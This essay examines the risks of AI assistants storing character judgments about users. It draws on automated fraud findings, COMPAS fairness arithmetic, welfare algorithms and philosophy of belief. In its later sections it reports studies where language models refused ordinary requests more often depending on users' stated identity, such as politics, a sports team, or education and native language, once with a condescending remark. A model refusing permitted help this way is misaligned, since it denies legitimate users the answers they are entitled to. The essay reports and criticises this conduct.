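A label such as "User is dangerous" also leaves out the probability, so a model that reads it months later can't apply the rule. Pollanen suggests that courts print a warning beside each high-risk rating that such flags are right about one time in nine. A memory entry could include a similar warning that flags like it are right about one time in 100. A designer who had to add that warning might reasonably decide not to store the entry.

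### Michigan's automated fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency used the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to draw conclusions about people's intentions, and later reviews showed how often those conclusions were wrong. MiDAS compared what benefit claimants reported with what their employers reported. Between October 2013 and August 2015, it could issue a fraud finding without any staff member examining the case.

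According to the claimants in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc*, a case in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, MiDAS averaged a person's income over a whole quarter. If a woman earned $7,800 in the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter, then lost her job and truthfully reported no income for the other seven, the system would credit her with $600 in every week, making her honest reports look false.

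The system next sent a questionnaire to her online account. It asked whether she had intentionally provided false information, but didn't explain why the agency suspected her. If she picked the wrong answer or didn't reply within ten days, the system concluded that she had knowingly deceived the agency. Some questionnaires went to accounts that people no longer used, because MiDAS also checked claims from the previous six years. Justia's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), which summarizes a later appeal ruling, likewise says that an unreturned questionnaire led to a finding of fraud.

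The agency demanded the benefits back, plus a penalty of four times that amount. According to the claimants, the total was regularly between $10,000 and $50,000, and one of them lost her home. The Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) describes how the agency told Grant Bauserman that he had intentionally misled it and owed $19,910. He protested on time, but the agency still took his tax refund. Almost ten months after accusing him, it declared its findings "null and void" and later returned the money. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that the fund holding such penalties and interest grew from just over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016.

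Michigan first reviewed 22,427 of the 53,633 cases that the system had flagged. It found no fraud in 20,965 of them, or 93%, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). A fuller review covered 62,784 cases in which people hadn't appealed. The State of Michigan's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) reports that the agency reversed 85% of the findings that the computer had made alone, and 44% of the findings in cases the computer had passed to an investigator.

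In most of the reversed cases, MiDAS had correctly identified an overpayment but wrongly concluded that the person who received it had meant to commit fraud. An assistant would make the same kind of mistake if it correctly recorded Marta's March request and concluded from it that she was controlling.

These errors came mainly from averaging people's income and treating silence as guilt, which would have produced false accusations even if fraud had been common. In *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan called MiDAS "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". A current language model would probably recognize that someone who doesn't answer a message may not have seen it, but it could still have difficulty distinguishing a mistake from a lie.

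The agency stopped making automatic fraud findings in August 2015, and Michigan later banned findings based solely on discrepancies a computer had identified. In 2022, the state's Supreme Court ruled that claimants could seek damages. The resulting $20 million settlement received final approval in January 2024, according to the State of Michigan's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024).

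*Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) reports that the settlement covered about 3,000 people, although the agency had accused nearly 50,000 of fraud. One reason is that the case could include only people from whom the state first collected money on or after 9 March 2015 (State of Michigan, 2022). In a separate federal case, an appeals court ruled in 2023 that the agency's supervisors weren't liable, because the remaining claimants hadn't shown that the procedures violated clearly established law.

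Missing real fraud is expensive too. Axios' *Michigan cracks down on unemployment fraud* (2023) reports that, according to an audit, the state overpaid more than $6 billion after March 2020 on claims it should have flagged for review. States Newsroom's *Michigan lawmakers press agency head on efforts to address fraudulent unemployment claims* (2026) reports that the agency's improper payment rate is still 21%, against a target of less than 10%. But a review harms an honest claimant far less than an automatic accusation does, so the agency can justify a review at a much lower probability of fraud.

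### The father whom Google flagged

In February 2021, a father in San Francisco photographed his toddler's swollen genitals, and the family sent the photos to a doctor. His phone backed them up to Google, whose AI flagged them as possible child abuse. Google disabled his account two days after he took them. The New York Times' *A dad took photos of his naked toddler for the doctor* (2022) identifies him only as Mark. He lost more than ten years of emails, contacts and photos. Google was also his phone company, so he lost his number and could no longer receive the security codes he needed to sign in to other services.

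The police investigated Mark and concluded that no crime had occurred. He sent their report to Google, which still refused to restore the account. A father in Houston had much the same experience that week, and the police cleared him too. According to Pixel Envy's *From 2022, on Google’s Account Locking Practices*, neither man ever got his account back.

Google's human reviewers looked at the same pictures as the software, and the company said they hadn't noticed any rash or redness. Knowing that a nurse had asked for the photos would have helped them more than looking more closely.

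Google then searched the rest of Mark's account and found a video of a young child in bed with an unclothed woman, which it also considered a problem. Mark no longer had access to the video, but thought it probably showed his wife and son one morning. Parents of small children often have innocent pictures of this kind, so the video was much weaker evidence against him than a reviewer might have assumed.

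Two cases are too few to estimate an error rate. Google disabled more than 270,000 accounts in 2021 for breaking its rules on child sexual abuse material, according to *Google Changes Appeals Process for Suspected Child Abuse Images* (2023). Many or nearly all of those decisions may have been right. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, cites two small samples from other companies. LinkedIn reviewed 75 accounts that it had reported to European authorities and confirmed abuse material in 31. Facebook studied 150 reported accounts and judged that 75% had shared images without malicious intent, for example out of outrage. As in Michigan, a system could correctly identify what someone did but misjudge why they did it.

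*Thoughts on child safety on commodity platforms* (2022) warns that systems for classifying whole accounts will perform worse on child abusers than on more common offenders, because abusers' accounts are so rare.

Preventing child abuse is so beneficial that the decision rule could support reporting a photograph even if it was probably innocent. It is much harder to see how the rule could support keeping Mark's account closed once the police had looked into the reason for the photographs and cleared him.

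### Honest customers whom shops turn away

Payment fraud is much more common than serious violence, which should make it easier to detect accurately. Merchants report that an average of 3.5% of their online orders are fraudulent, according to Visa's *2026 Global eCommerce Payments & Fraud Report* (2026). That base rate is 350 times the one in the example, so about 78% of the imaginary detector's flags would be correct.

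Real fraud screening seems to be less accurate. About 65% of merchants in Visa's survey put their false positive rate between 2% and 10%, mostly towards the lower end. Suppose 350 of a shop's 10,000 orders are fraudulent, and it wrongly rejects 3% of the honest ones. It turns away about 290 honest customers. Even if it also stops every fraudster, nearly half the people it rejects have done nothing wrong. PYMNTS's *47% of Merchants Report False Declines Cost Them Sales* gives an estimate of $50 billion in lost revenue across the industry.

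These are merchants' own estimates, which are hard for them to check. If a shop accepts a fraudulent order, the cardholder will probably dispute the charge, but a customer whose honest order is rejected may buy elsewhere without telling the shop.

### What persistence adds

The mistake may waste only a few minutes of a shopper's time, but a stored judgment can affect every later conversation. Suppose an assistant stores nothing but wrongly distrusts harmless users in 1% of conversations. Someone who has 300 conversations a year will get worse answers in about three of them and probably won't notice. If the assistant judges each user once, with the same error rate, and stores the result, 99 in 100 harmless users are unaffected, and the other gets worse answers in all 300. The total number of affected conversations is the same, but one person gets worse answers permanently and may not know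 why.

More users are wrongly judged over time if the system keeps checking and a single flag is enough for a lasting label. If the system had a 1% chance of wrongly flagging a harmless user in each conversation, and the errors were independent, about 95% of harmless users would have the label after 300 conversations each. The real figure would be lower, because the detector would tend to wrongly flag the same people repeatedly, such as the novelist.

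Requiring many suspicious signs helps less than it seems. Pollanen (2025), in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, imagines a system that checks 1,000 details about each person and flags anyone with at least 15 suspicious ones. Each detail looks suspicious by chance in 0.5% of innocent people. The chance that 15 particular details all look suspicious is almost unimaginably small, about 3 in 10³⁵. But the system accepts any 15 of the 1,000, so it flags about 226 innocent people in every million. If the threshold stays at 15 while the record gets longer, the same formula gives:

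| Details on file | Suspicious by chance, on average | Innocent people flagged per million |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5 | 226 |
| 2,000 | 10 | about 83,000 |
| 3,000 | 15 | about 534,000 |

An assistant's record of a user can grow every day, so a rule that seems strict in the first month could eventually flag most of the assistant's longest-standing users just because they have talked to it so much. Pollanen adds that false alerts become more likely when suspicious details tend to occur together, as they would for someone who writes about crime. The company could avoid some of these false alerts by raising the threshold as the record grows, or by counting only recent signs.

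A wrong judgment can also take away the means of disproving it. The investigator in Mark's case couldn't reach him because Google had shut down his phone number and email address. Pollanen discusses a related problem in courts, which see how people behave after release but never learn whether someone they detained would have stayed out of trouble. If an assistant refuses to explain location sharing to Marta, she can't show that she would have used it with her father's agreement. She may also start rewording her requests to get past the refusals, which a system that had already flagged her could record as further evidence against her.

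Even when the assistant helps, it seldom gets information about the outcome, so the company can't easily tell which of its labels are wrong.

### What feedback would require

A defender of these systems could reply that fraud detection also makes mistakes, and that feedback and human review reduce them. The figures partly support this. Merchants screen about 21% of orders by hand and approve most of those, declining only 18%. In Michigan, findings that involved an investigator were overturned much less often than those the computer made alone, though 44% were still overturned. The investigators may also have handled different kinds of cases.

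A chat provider could estimate its false positive rate quite easily. Because almost all users are harmless, the rate is close to the share of users it flags in a random sample. If it flags 1% of the sample but has good reason to think that only 1 user in 10,000 is dangerous, nearly all those flags must be wrong. Counting the dangerous users it misses is much harder. With the detector in the example, the provider would have to examine about a million unflagged accounts, on average, to find one.

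The company would also need to find out which flags were wrong. Reviewing the 10.1 million flagged users in the example, at ten minutes each, would take about 840 full-time staff a year, which a large AI company could afford. But they would read the private conversations of about 10 million people who had done nothing wrong. They would also need information that the detector didn't have, or they would tend to repeat its mistakes, as Google's reviewers did. They could ask the user for an explanation, and the police could tell the company what became of the threats it had reported.

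The provider could test whether labels help by hiding them from the model for a random half of flagged users and comparing the results. It would be unethical to include users who had made credible threats, but the provider could run the test on ordinary requests, where most of the harm to innocent users would occur. If the model gave better answers without the labels and no more people misused those answers, the provider would have good reason to delete the labels.

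Someone at the company must then act on the results. According to Government Technology, records show that Michigan officials should have known about a problem with MiDAS's data more than a year before they stopped letting the system run without human checks. A chat provider would have to correct the original entry and any later entries that relied on it, which is possible only if the provider has kept track of where each entry came from.

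This kind of feedback works best for a prediction that events can prove wrong, such as that a user will attack someone within 90 days. The company could at least count the flagged users known to have attacked someone by then. Reviewers could only compare a label like "controlling" with their own opinions of Marta.

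## Which users would bear the errors

A detector that wrongly flags 1% of harmless users may flag some of them much more often than others. Suppose that one user in 100 has an innocent reason to send alarming messages, such as a job in computer security, and that the detector wrongly flags these users 20 times as often as everyone else. With an overall false positive rate of 1%, it would wrongly flag about one in six of them, and a company that looked only at the overall rate wouldn't notice.

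### The dispute over COMPAS

The best-known argument about uneven errors concerns COMPAS, one of the court tools in Pollanen's study, which scores defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. In 2016, ProPublica, an American nonprofit newsroom, concluded that it was biased against Black defendants. Its journalists obtained scores from 2013 and 2014 in Broward County, Florida, and searched criminal records for new arrests over the following two years. They counted any score of 5 or more as "higher risk" (*How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*).

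| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Share who reoffended | 51% | 39% |
| Of those who didn't reoffend, share with a higher-risk score | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| Of those who reoffended, share with a low score | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Of those with a higher-risk score, share who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

The second row gives the false positive rates, which were almost twice as high for Black defendants. In its *Response to ProPublica*, Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, denied that this was racial bias. It argued that a higher-risk score meant about the same thing for both groups, as the last row shows. A judge could expect roughly six in ten defendants with such a score to reoffend, whatever their race.

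Both sides used the same data but started with different groups. The journalists counted how many of the people who didn't reoffend had received a higher-risk score from COMPAS, while Northpointe counted how many of the people with higher-risk scores reoffended. A judge deciding whom to release needs Northpointe's figure, but a defendant who won't reoffend has more reason to care about the journalists'.

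*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica had mistakenly kept too many reoffenders in its dataset. Correcting the mistake lowers the overall reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2%, which also changes the share of people scored as higher-risk who reoffended. It has little effect on the false positive rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds.

Differences in age and criminal record explain part of the gap. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) found that among people who didn't reoffend, the odds of a higher-risk score were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones. After she adjusted for age, sex, earlier offenses and the seriousness of the charge, the odds were still 1.7 times as high.

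The scores behind these figures are more than ten years old and come from a single county, so they don't show how large the gap is in the tools courts use today. Pollanen's 2026 figures for COMPAS come from the same county. The arithmetic behind the dispute still holds, however, and would apply to an AI assistant that scored its users.

### Why both sides could be right

Chouldechova showed that four quantities are tied together:

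FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the base rate (the share of the group who reoffend), and PPV is again the share of flags that are right. FPR is the false positive rate, and FNR is the false negative rate (the share of reoffenders the tool fails to flag).

The formula follows from counting people. In a group of N people, pN reoffend, and the tool correctly flags (1 − FNR) × pN of them. It makes (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong flags for every correct one, so multiplying the two gives the number of wrong flags. Dividing that number by the (1 − p)N people who don't reoffend gives the false positive rate.

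Suppose a tool works equally well for two groups: in each, 60% of its flags are right and it misses 40% of reoffenders. The groups differ only in how many people reoffend.

| | Group A (p = 0.5) | Group B (p = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| People in the group | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reoffenders | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffenders whom the tool flags | 300 | 180 |
| Others whom the tool flags | 200 | 120 |
| People who don't reoffend | 500 | 700 |
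| False positive rate | 40% | 17% |

A law-abiding member of group A is more than twice as likely to be flagged as a law-abiding member of group B, although a flag is equally likely to be correct in both groups. This can happen even if the tool has no information about group membership. A more honest developer wouldn't help, because any tool with these values of PPV and FNR would have the same false positive rates in these groups.

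A developer could equalize the false positive rates by letting the tool miss more Black reoffenders. In the Broward County data, COMPAS would have had to miss about 70% of them, rather than the 28% it did miss, to bring the false positive rate for Black defendants down to the rate for white defendants while keeping its flags equally reliable for both groups. Alternatively, courts could set a different cutoff for each group. Chouldechova thinks this may be preferable in some cases, but a flag would then mean a different level of risk depending on the defendant's race.

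Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a matching result for scores that are probabilities instead of simple flags. They considered three conditions:

- Among people with a given score, the same share in each group should turn out to have the property, and that share should equal the score.
- People who have the property should get the same average score in each group.
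- People who don't have it should also get the same average score in each group.

All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the tool predicts perfectly. All three can nearly hold only if one of these conditions is nearly met.

The same trade-off exists when the harm is very rare, as it would be among an assistant's users. When p is tiny, 1 − p is almost 1, so the false positive rate is nearly proportional to the base rate. If serious violence were twice as common among male users as among female users, a detector whose flags were equally reliable for both would wrongly flag harmless men about twice as often as harmless women. If it wrongly flagged both at the same rate and caught the same share of dangerous users, a flagged man would be about twice as likely to be dangerous as a flagged woman. The company would have to choose between these, and a harmless man could reasonably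 object to being wrongly flagged more often because he has no control over what other men do.

The harm from unequal error rates depends on what the assistant does with a flag. Chouldechova points out that some risk scores are used to decide who gets help, so a higher score can benefit the person. If an assistant only suggests calling an office's front desk, suggesting it more often to some groups does little harm. If it stores "User is dangerous", the same difference in error rates means that one group gets worse answers for years.

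### When the record is a poor stand-in

The formula treats the outcome as known, but the Broward County data recorded arrests, and many people commit crimes without being caught. Chouldechova cites 2015 FBI figures showing that police had cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. Using a poor proxy for the outcome causes measurement bias, a separate problem from unequal base rates.

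Suppose that 40% of people in each of two neighborhoods reoffend, but the police catch half of the reoffenders in one neighborhood and a quarter in the other. The records will show reoffending rates of 20% and 10%. A tool trained on them would rate people from the first neighborhood as twice as dangerous. It would pass any test that compared its scores with later arrests, and predicting arrests more accurately wouldn't make it fairer.

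An AI assistant would have to infer a user's character from their conversations, and two equally gentle people could have very different conversation histories because one of them edits horror films.

In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, which led the government to resign in January 2021, the tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, often over something as small as a missing signature, and ordered many to repay all the benefits they had received. One input to its risk model was whether an applicant had Dutch nationality. A mistake on a form is weak evidence of dishonesty, and presumably even weaker when the applicant completed the form in a second language.

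Amsterdam then tried to build a welfare model that would avoid such discrimination. Guo and Geiger (2025), in *Inside Amsterdam’s high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI*, report that the city hoped to end a decade-long run of discriminatory algorithms. According to the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged*, the model, called Smart Check, gave each welfare application a risk score based on municipal data such as addresses, family composition, income and earlier claims. The city meant it to replace random selection of applications for staff to investigate.

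Amsterdam revised its model after finding bias in testing. Some biases, including one against women, remained when the city tried the model on real applications, and the city abandoned it, according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund's *Inside Amsterdam's 'Responsible' Algorithm* (2025). The city deserves credit for checking and for acting on what it found. But its experience gives AI companies reason to doubt that correcting a memory system on simulated users will correct it for real ones.

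People disagreed about Smart Check while the project was still under way. According to the Rainforest Journalism Fund, de Koning, a participant, saw it as progress towards a fairer and more transparent welfare system, while de Zwart, a critic, thought no technical adjustment could remove the risk to applicants' rights. The failed pilot doesn't settle the disagreement, because a better model might have passed, but it does show that good intentions and a test for bias weren't enough for this one to succeed.

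### What assistants do with a user's identity

Assistants can treat people differently without scoring them. Lerman and Dover found demographic biases in some models' decisions about people a user described. Other experiments have varied the information the model has about the user.

Fang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Personalization Trap*, tested whether a stored social profile changes how well a model understands emotions. They wrote two versions of each of 30 profiles, one with advantages such as money and useful connections and the other with obstacles. They added these profiles to the instructions of 15 models, then asked questions from a standard test about how people in short stories would feel. In one question, Kevin unexpectedly learns that he will be promoted, and the right answer is joy. The user's wealth has no bearing on what Kevin feels, and reviewers had also removed questions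 whose answers might reasonably depend on someone's background.

Adding a profile significantly changed the scores of 11 models, nearly always for the worse. The table shows the share of correct answers for five of the models, including two exceptions.

| Model | No profile | Advantaged user | Disadvantaged user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.9% | 80.1% | 77.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.9% | 81.6% | 76.6% |
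| Llama 4 Maverick | 78.6% | 76.0% | 70.8% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 63.6% | 69.9% | 69.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 63.6% | 58.7% | 65.6% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost about 11 points when it had any user profile, and only about 3 more when the user was disadvantaged, so irrelevant information lowered its score more than social bias did. DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Maverick lost more from the disadvantage than from having a profile. Newer models have replaced most of these, and a mistake about Kevin's feelings isn't a judgment of the user. But a model that misreads feelings could also misread motives, for example by mistaking a frightened person for a hostile one.

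The researchers also tried to train the bias out of two small models, using 500 pairs of good and bad answers in which the good answer did not use the irrelevant profile. In Gemma-2-2B, a 5.5-point advantage for privileged users became a 2.3-point disadvantage. In Qwen-3-1.7B, the gap fell from 1.7 points to 0.4. Both models became somewhat worse at following instructions, but the results suggest that developers can reduce the bias.

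A user's stated identity can also affect whether a model helps. Li, Chen and Saphra (2024), in *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans*, sent GPT-3.5 more than 225,000 requests, most of them after a short introduction from an invented user. The model refused 44% of requests for conservative political arguments when the user was conservative and 76% when the user was liberal. It refused 68% of conservatives' requests for liberal arguments and 40% of liberals'. It also refused fans of the Los Angeles Chargers, an American football team, more often than fans of the Philadelphia Eagles.

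The political differences are large and probably reflect sycophancy more than distrust, since the model seems to have withheld arguments the user was likely to dislike. The model also refused women, younger people and Asian Americans more often when they asked for dangerous or illegal information. This second result is less certain because each group consisted of only five biographies written by ChatGPT. Refusals of such requests also differed significantly between two sets of biographies for the same ethnic group, so some of the apparent effect of identity could come from other details in the biographies.

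Later studies have found similar effects in some models but not in others. Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *No for Some, Yes for Others*, told 16 open models to answer as a person of a certain race, religion, gender or disability. This is only a near replication, because the identity was assigned to the model, not the user. When the models were asked to rate how offensive a text was, refusals fell from 87% in Llama2-13B to 0.1% in the later Llama3.2-3B. Over two generations of Gemma, however, refusals rose from 0.2% in a 7-billion-parameter model to 13% in a 9-billion-parameter one. The researchers conclude that earlier work probably overestimated the effect of personas, and that the choice of model and task matters more.

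Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, tested the effects of what users say about themselves and how they write separately. Gemma-3-12B was 7.5 percentage points more likely to refuse a user who said he was Black than one who said he was white, while Qwen-3-VL-8B refused nobody. Writing the instruction in African American English, without stating a race, didn't raise refusals in the same way. About 98% of Gemma's refusals were evasions, such as requests for the full prompt, so some may reflect confusion more than suspicion, but the user still didn't get an answer.

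Two other studies from 2026 suggest that the problem persists. *Framing the Narrative* found that Llama models refused the same political question more often when the user's biography suggested they were conservative. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* reports that Llama-3-8B refused to respond to the sentence "Judaism is my heritage and my identity", which asks for nothing harmful. It also found that differences between groups were often larger in smaller and regional models than in the leading ones.

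In a small follow-up test, Yildirim replaced the mental health condition with a physical disability or a chronic illness, and refusals didn't consistently rise. This makes it less likely that the models were reacting to any mention of health, though the test covered only three models and can't show that stigma was the cause.

### People who are easy to misread

People such as security workers, crime writers and abuse survivors would be easy to misread even if a system ignored their race, gender and politics, because their innocent requests can resemble harmful ones. The experiments above didn't test these groups, so how often assistants misjudge them is unknown.

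Companies pay penetration testers to break into their computer systems and report the weaknesses. A tester's questions resemble a criminal's because she does much of what a criminal does, but with permission, usually under a contract that the assistant never sees. A system that counts alarming requests would penalize her more the more she worked. She could at least show a credential from her employer.

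Crime writers have fewer ways to prove what they are doing. A published novelist can point to her books, but a first-time novelist like Marta may have only draft chapters to show, and anyone can write a chapter to get an answer. If an assistant trusted published authors more, it would make fewer mistakes overall, but most of the remaining ones would affect beginners.

A mistake could be much more dangerous for abuse survivors. A woman planning to leave a violent husband might ask how to hide money, delete messages, get into his phone to save his threats, or find out where he is. These requests look deceptive and controlling if the assistant doesn't know the reason for them, and she may not give it because he might read the conversation. A stored entry such as "User is deceptive" could then lead the assistant to withhold help she urgently needs. If her husband reads her memory page, he could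 also use the entry against her.

An abuser might send the same requests and describe himself as the victim. The assistant can't safely believe everyone who claims to be in danger, but it can't ask survivors for a police report either, since many never go to the police. It could often help without deciding whether the user is the victim or the abuser, by giving information that is useful to a victim and much less useful to an abuser, such as how to contact a domestic violence service or check one's own phone for tracking software.

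A single word can make second-language speakers seem ruder or more sinister than they are. A German speaker who writes that he wants to "control" his mother's phone may only want to check it, which is what the German verb *kontrollieren* usually means. A person could ask what he meant, but if a background process recorded "User is controlling" a week later, it would probably do so without that clarification.

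In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) put short user biographies before ordinary multiple-choice questions. Claude 3 Opus refused almost 11% of the time when the biography described a less-educated non-native speaker of English, compared with 3.61% without a biography. In one refusal, it told the user that a question seemed "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village". GPT-4 and Llama 3 showed no such increase in refusals.

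That refusal reflects a judgment about ability more than morals, and these models are now old. The biographies were also caricatures, as the researchers acknowledge. But Claude withheld answers from some less-educated or foreign users that it gave to others, on subjects including drugs, weapons and women's health. A user who needed that information would have gone without it whether the refusal was based on their perceived competence or honesty.

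### Whether a score would be fairer than an impression

Forbidding companies to score users wouldn't remove these differences. GPT-3.5 had no score for Chargers fans, yet it refused their requests more often than those of Eagles fans. Judges and human moderators also form impressions that they rarely write down, and Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem applies to them too. Scoring at least applies the same rule to everyone, and recorded scores give investigators something to examine. The journalists could measure COMPAS's errors only because Broward County had kept the scores.

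Scores may also be more accurate. Chouldechova cites a large body of research finding that statistical risk tools are generally more accurate than professional judgment, and warns against abandoning them because of bad headlines. Whether the tools outperform laypeople is more disputed. Dressel and Farid argued that laypeople predict reoffending at least as accurately and fairly as COMPAS. *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid* replies that COMPAS was more accurate than individual laypeople and as good as a group of 20.

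These are good reasons to prefer a recorded estimate of a specific harm to a hidden impression, where the law allows such scores. But a numerical score can still be opaque. ProPublica reported that Northpointe didn't publish the calculations behind COMPAS, so defendants couldn't find out what had raised their scores. Outsiders could detect a pattern across thousands of people, but an individual defendant had little basis for challenging their own score.

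Checking an assistant would be harder still. In Broward County, the journalists had the scores, the later arrests and each defendant's recorded race. An AI company would have the scores but few of the outcomes, and it often wouldn't know a user's race, first language or history of abuse. Asking millions of people for such details would be intrusive, and guessing them would introduce more errors.

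A company could test its system on pairs of invented users instead of asking real users about themselves. It could give the system two histories that are identical except that one contains a language learner's mistakes, or except that in one the user says she is afraid of her husband, and then compare what the system stores. Outside researchers could run the same tests if the company gave them access. The results would show whether an irrelevant detail had changed a score or a relevant one had been ignored, but not whether any score was correct.

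An appeals process could correct some of the remaining mistakes, but it may not reassure the people most likely to need it. The Max Planck Society reports that the prospect of a right to appeal only slightly increased benefit recipients' trust in AI welfare decisions and didn't change their basic opposition. Appealing is also harder for some users than for others. The penetration tester can send a contract in an afternoon, while the woman hiding from her husband would have to explain herself in writing to a stranger, on a phone he may be able to read.

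## Whether judging a person's character can wrong them

Suppose Marta really is controlling, and an assistant has concluded this from years of good evidence. Most objections about base rates, biased samples and uneven errors no longer apply, because the entry about her is true. She might still resent the assistant for having an opinion of her character at all. Whether her complaint would be legitimate depends partly on whether a belief can wrong the person it is about, which philosophers dispute.

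### Beliefs that wrong people

Suppose you have struggled with alcohol for years but have been sober for eight months. At a work reception, someone spills wine on your sleeve. Your spouse smells it when you get home, and you can see from her eyes that she thinks you have been drinking. *Doxastic Wronging* (Basu and Schroeder 2018) uses this example to argue that people can wrong each other by what they believe, as well as by what they say and do. A doxastic wrong, in this sense, is a wrong to a particular person that consists in the belief itself and depends on its content.

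Their main evidence is which apologies would satisfy you. Your spouse could apologize for not asking you first or for letting her suspicion show, but either apology would seem incomplete if she still believed you had been drinking.

One objection is that we can't be blamed for what we don't control, and our beliefs are determined by the evidence. Basu and Schroeder reply that we have more control than that. For example, someone who hears good evidence about the name of a celebrity's dog may not care enough to form a belief about it. The objection is even weaker when applied to an assistant's memory, because a company can decide which conclusions the system may store, though the company would then presumably deserve any blame.

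A harder objection is that evidence alone should settle what we believe. In *How Can Beliefs Wrong?*, Marušić and White (2018) set out this objection, although they think that beliefs can wrong people. Whether a belief would insult Marta has no bearing on whether it is true, so the insult seems to be the wrong kind of reason to reject the belief. If the evidence doesn't support the belief, that is reason enough to reject it, and the moral reason seems redundant.

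Basu and Schroeder's answer is moral encroachment, the claim that the moral stakes affect how much evidence a belief needs. Schroeder (2018), in *When Beliefs Wrong*, compares this to a peanut allergy. Someone with the allergy will want more evidence than other people before concluding that a sandwich contains almond butter rather than peanut butter. The allergy isn't evidence about the sandwich, but it makes a mistake more dangerous. In the same way, at a club where nearly all the staff are Black and nearly all the members are white, a member who sees a Black man may have good statistical evidence that he is on the staff. The member still needs more evidence before believing it, because the mistake would be insulting.

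A critic could explain the sandwich case without moral encroachment. Someone who is 95% sure that the sandwich contains almond butter can remain 95% sure and still decline to eat it, because a 5% chance of a trip to the hospital is too high. On this view, the stakes affect what we should do but not how confident we should be, which depends only on the evidence. According to *A Tale of Two Doctrines* (Basu, 2021), a successful argument for moral encroachment has to show that some beliefs can't be justified without moral considerations, which the sandwich case doesn't seem to do.

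Even if Basu and Schroeder are right, their view gives Marta little ground for complaint when the judgment is accurate. They hold that a belief never wrongs anyone if it has enough evidence to meet the higher standard. Schroeder adds that beliefs wrong people only when they are false and diminish them, for example by making their conduct seem worse than it is. He discusses a manager who suspects that a young married woman has applied for a job because of its maternity benefits. If the manager happens to be right, he hasn't wronged her, though his belief may still be irrational and morally careless because he had too little evidence. Marta could therefore complain about a true entry based on one request during a breakup, but not about a true entry based on years of good evidence.

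Some philosophers say that a belief can wrong someone even when the evidence supports it. Enoch and Spectre, in *There Is No Such Thing As Doxastic Wrongdoing*, object that nobody could coherently withhold a belief they think the evidence supports. A loyal friend would have to think, "The evidence shows that he behaved shamefully, but I don't believe he did." The problem is less serious for an assistant's memory, because a company can choose not to store a well-supported conclusion without contradicting itself, just as a doctor can leave true gossip out of a patient's notes.

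Enoch and Spectre also reject the more modest view. Suppose your spouse smells the wine and doesn't conclude that you have been drinking, but her confidence that you have rises from 10% that morning to 80%. You would probably be hurt for much the same reason, yet it is hard to fault her for responding to relevant evidence. Enoch and Spectre think any wrong is in something related, such as not giving you a chance to explain. They also point out that we may badly want certain people to find us attractive, but nobody wrongs us by failing to.

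This seems a better account of what Marta could reasonably demand from an assistant. If her complaint is about what the company does before and after reaching its conclusion, she can ask for specific things, such as a chance to explain herself and limits on how the system uses the entry. If she objected to the belief itself, replacing "User is controlling" with "Controlling: 80%" would hardly address her complaint.

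### Whether a stored entry is a belief

The dispute about beliefs would be irrelevant to an assistant that had none. In *Toward an Ethics of AI Belief*, Ma and Valton (2023) define believing something as, roughly, being disposed to reason and act as if it were true. They accept that current AI systems may have only "belief-like states", but think most of the ethical questions would be the same.

On this definition, the system has something like a belief that Marta is controlling when it is disposed to retrieve the sentence "User is controlling" and treat her accordingly. Having the sentence in a database isn't enough, since it could equally be a line from Marta's thriller. Asking whether the belief wrongs her is then nearly the same as asking whether the disposition to use the sentence does.

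COMPAS, the court tool, gave a risk score of 8 to Brisha Borden, a Black woman whose record consisted of four juvenile misdemeanors. It gave a 3 to Vernon Prater, a white man whose record included two armed robberies. The two researchers agree that an unjust sentence would wrong Borden. One of them thinks the score itself also wronged her, but the other doesn't share this intuition if nobody ever acted on the score or made it known.

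One idea in Schroeder's paper avoids much of this disagreement. Holding a belief can count as a wrong when it makes the believer likely to act wrongly, because it puts another person at risk. A jealous wife who hides her suspicions very well puts her husband at little risk. Language models are much less able to keep a judgment from affecting what they do, since irrelevant entries often affected the answers of the models that Pulipaka and colleagues tested. A company that stores "User is controlling" therefore risks giving Marta worse help with her tenancy dispute. Schroeder confines his account to false beliefs, but the risk to her exists even if the entry is true.

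Schroeder also thinks that beliefs can damage a relationship without leading to any action, because close relationships partly consist of what people believe about each other. A father who secretly doubts that his daughter could become an engineer may wrong her even if he always encourages her. It is less plausible that an assistant could wrong a user this way, since Schroeder considers such beliefs more serious between people who are close than between strangers, though someone who confides in an assistant every night might consider that relationship close.

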